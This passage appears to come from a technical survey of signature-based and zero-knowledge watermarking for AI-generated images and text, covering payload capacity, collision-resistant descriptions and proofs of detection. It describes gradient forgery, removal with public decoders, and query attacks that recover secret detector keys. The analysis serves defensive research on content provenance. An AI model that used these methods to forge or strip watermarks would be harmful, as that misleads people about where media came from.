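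The proof starts with a forged picture that passes the check, so its payload contains a description with a valid signature. If the provider never signed that description, the forger has broken the signature scheme. If the provider did sign it, the forged picture has a description close to that of some other picture, so the forger has found a collision. The payload watermark doesn't have to resist forgery, because an attacker who can write any payload still can't write a new valid signature.

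### Fitting the signature into the picture

The table compares the sizes of common signatures with those of image descriptions from two networks that Fairoze and colleagues tested. SSCD is designed to find copies of images, and DINOv2 is general-purpose. The description sizes are calculated at 8 bits per number instead of the usual 32.

| Part of the payload | Bits |
|---|---|
| RSA signature | 3,072 |
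| ECDSA signature | 512 |
| BLS signature | 384 |
| Smallest SSCD description | 4,096 |
| Smallest DINOv2 description | about 1.6 million |

SynthID-O carries 136 bits and Video Seal up to 256, so neither can hold even the shortest signature. The DINOv2 description is about as large as an uncompressed colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels. Training an existing design to carry a longer payload may not work. In *MetaSeal*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained HiDDeN to carry 512 bits instead of about 30, and its bit accuracy fell to about chance.

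Larger payloads have since become possible. In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) enlarged Video Seal to make Chunky Seal, which carries 1,024 bits at 45.3 dB. But a signature fails verification if a single bit is wrong, and Chunky Seal's decoder misreads an average of about 3 bits in an unedited picture and 18 after a moderate crop.

An error-correcting code can repair these mistakes but uses some of the payload. With a standard BCH code of 1,023 bits, correcting each error takes at most 10 bits, so correcting up to 40 errors leaves at least 623 bits for data. An ECDSA signature would then leave 111 bits for the description, and a BLS signature 239. Even at one bit per number, the smallest SSCD description needs 512 bits. Chunky Seal therefore has room for a signature, but not also for a description as detailed as the ones tested.

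Capacity will probably keep growing. Petrov and colleagues calculate that pictures could hold far more than current systems put in them, and a simple hand-built method stored 456,509 bits in a plain grey picture at 42 dB, although that payload didn't have to survive any editing. Gesny and Giboulot report that their keyed system, SNW, has about 2.5 times the capacity of Meta's Pixel Seal. However, Chunky Seal's embedder has about a billion parameters, over 90 times as many as Video Seal's, and Petrov and colleagues say that it is slow, which makes it hard to deploy at scale.

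A provider can also avoid the problem by storing the signature and description in a public database and putting only a record number in the picture. Fairoze and colleagues suggest encrypting each record with a key carried in the picture, so only someone who has the picture can read its record. A 40-bit record number, enough for a trillion pictures, and a 128-bit key take 168 bits, which would fit in Video Seal with some room for error correction. The signature would still prevent the database's operator from inventing records, but nobody could check a picture while the database was offline.

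For text, *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids long payloads by signing a public list of short ones. Each text carries one payload, encoded in many faint hints, and the checker looks for the signed payload that best fits them. At least 96.7% of marked texts passed after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse. But dropping the long signature brings back the risk of forgery. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can compute the hints, an attacker can use them to write new text that carries a payload already on the list.

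### A description that attackers can't imitate

The collision-resistant description is the harder component to build. A forger who wants a genuine news photograph to pass as a provider's work can take any picture the provider has marked and decode its description and signature. The forger follows the gradient of the description network to alter the photograph until its description is close to the signed one, then uses the public embedder to write the copied payload into it. The altered photograph passes both checks, although the forger never broke the signature scheme.

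Fairoze and colleagues tested how well ten families of description networks resist this kind of change. Without an attack, SSCD rated two versions of the same picture as more similar than two unrelated pictures 98.6% of the time. After a 20-step gradient attack that changed no pixel by more than 4 grey levels, it did so only 5.7% of the time. The attack lowered the similarity of matching pictures and raised that of unrelated ones. Forgery needs only the second effect, so the result doesn't measure how often forgery would succeed, but it is still far from the negligible risk that the proof requires.

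DINOv2 resisted the attack better, and networks that compared ordinary pictures more accurately tended to be slightly harder to attack. Fairoze and colleagues hope that better vision models will eventually resist such attacks, but the correlation was weak and the attack was basic.

Apple's experience suggests that attackers can quickly find collisions once they have the weights. In 2021 the company put NeuralHash, a network for recognising known images of child abuse, on users' devices. Researchers soon showed how to alter a picture so that its hash matched an unrelated picture's hash.

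MetaSeal replaces the list of numbers with a caption written by a captioning model. The provider signs the caption and hides the caption and signature in the picture as a QR code, whose built-in error correction repairs small mistakes. The signature always verified in unedited pictures, at about 34 to 35 dB for 512 × 512 pixel pictures, but it survived only mild editing, such as JPEG compression at quality settings above 84.

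A caption is also easy to match, since many photographs fit "a man speaking at a podium". Zhou and colleagues tried and failed to move a valid QR code to another picture with a similar caption using a substitute for the embedding network, but they assume that attackers don't have the real network's weights. MetaSeal hides and reads the code with the same reversible network, so anyone who could run the reader on their own computer could also write copied codes into other pictures. To prevent this, a provider would have to keep the network on its servers, and checking would again depend on the provider.

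More recent work hasn't removed this obstacle. In October 2026, *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, which split a text watermark between two keys, still described the scheme as possible in principle but intractable in practice without more robust embeddings. Yang's optical watermark also signs a compact description of the picture, and is secure only if nobody can find a collision for that description. *Double Down on Defense* makes image fingerprints harder to evade but leaves stronger collision attacks to future work.

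*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) instead watermarks text using a signature that stays valid when the signed message changes slightly. The watermark's resistance to forgery comes entirely from that signature. To apply this method to images, researchers would still have to define "slight change" to include crops and filters but exclude changes that produce a different scene.

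### Removal without the secret key

Even a perfect version of the scheme would allow removal, because an attacker doesn't need a valid signature to destroy one. Anyone with the public decoder can follow its gradient until the payload has too many errors, or change the picture until its description no longer matches. Fairoze and colleagues say that no known watermark resists removal by an attacker with the weights.

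Signatures may make removal easier. A detector that counts matching bits in a 100-bit payload at the usual threshold fails only after the attacker flips 27 of them. In the Chunky Seal example, the error-correcting code can correct 40 errors out of 1,023 bits, so flipping about 4% of the bits is enough.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001) point out that someone with a public detection key can also run a query attack on their own, so query limits and monitoring have no effect.

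The scheme suits people who want their mark to stay on. A news agency could sign its photographs so that readers can confirm the source, and its subscribers would have no reason to remove the mark. The scheme is of little use for generated pictures that someone wants to pass off as photographs.

### Proving how a secret mark or detector works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) uses one to prove that a provider embedded a watermark correctly. The prompt, the random seed, the model and a secret key determine a pattern in the starting noise of a diffusion model. The provider publishes a commitment to 1,000 positions in the noise, which fixes their values without revealing them. The provider then proves, without disclosing the key, that the values at 32 of these positions follow the pattern.

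Anyone can also check for the pattern without the proof, by running the diffusion model backwards and computing a score. This check tolerates common edits, but attackers with the weights forged the pattern 76% of the time while changing no pixel by more than 2 grey levels. In the same test, they forged TrustMark, InvisMark and four other watermarks every time. No forgery passed when Ko and Kim also required the proof.

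Ko and Kim's proof includes a hash of the exact pixels, so it fails after any edit that changes them, much as a C2PA manifest does. It is also a separate 2.8-megabyte file that must accompany the picture. Ko and Kim concede that a plain signature is simpler if users trust the signer and only want to know whether the pixels have changed. Their proof adds evidence that the provider embedded the mark.

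Zero-knowledge detection instead proves that a provider ran its secret detector correctly on the picture a user submitted. This can work on edited pictures because the detector tolerates editing. For the linear detector in the earlier examples, the provider would publish a commitment to the secret vector *u*. When a user submits a picture *x*, the provider answers yes or no and proves that the committed vector gives a score on the corresponding side of the threshold.

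The user learns neither *u* nor the score, but knows that the provider didn't lie or use a different detector for an embarrassing picture. According to Fu and colleagues, the PVMark system does the same for text watermarks. Proofs for large networks take a lot of computation, so *ZK-WAGON* covers only the most important layers of an image generator.

The proof hides everything except the detector's answer, which is all a query attack needs. The sensitivity attack on the linear detector would still reveal every entry of *u* in 262,144 queries. Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González (2008), in *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection with Improved Robustness to Sensitivity Attacks*, acknowledge that zero-knowledge does not protect against this attack. They built a zero-knowledge version of a different detector, whose scoring rule is harder to attack with queries.

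Proofs can also interfere with other defences. A provider that answers at random near the threshold, or switches to another detection rule when it suspects an attack, can't prove that it ran the detector it committed to unless the committed program includes the randomness or the switch. If the program includes neither, the attacker can be sure that every proven answer is accurate.
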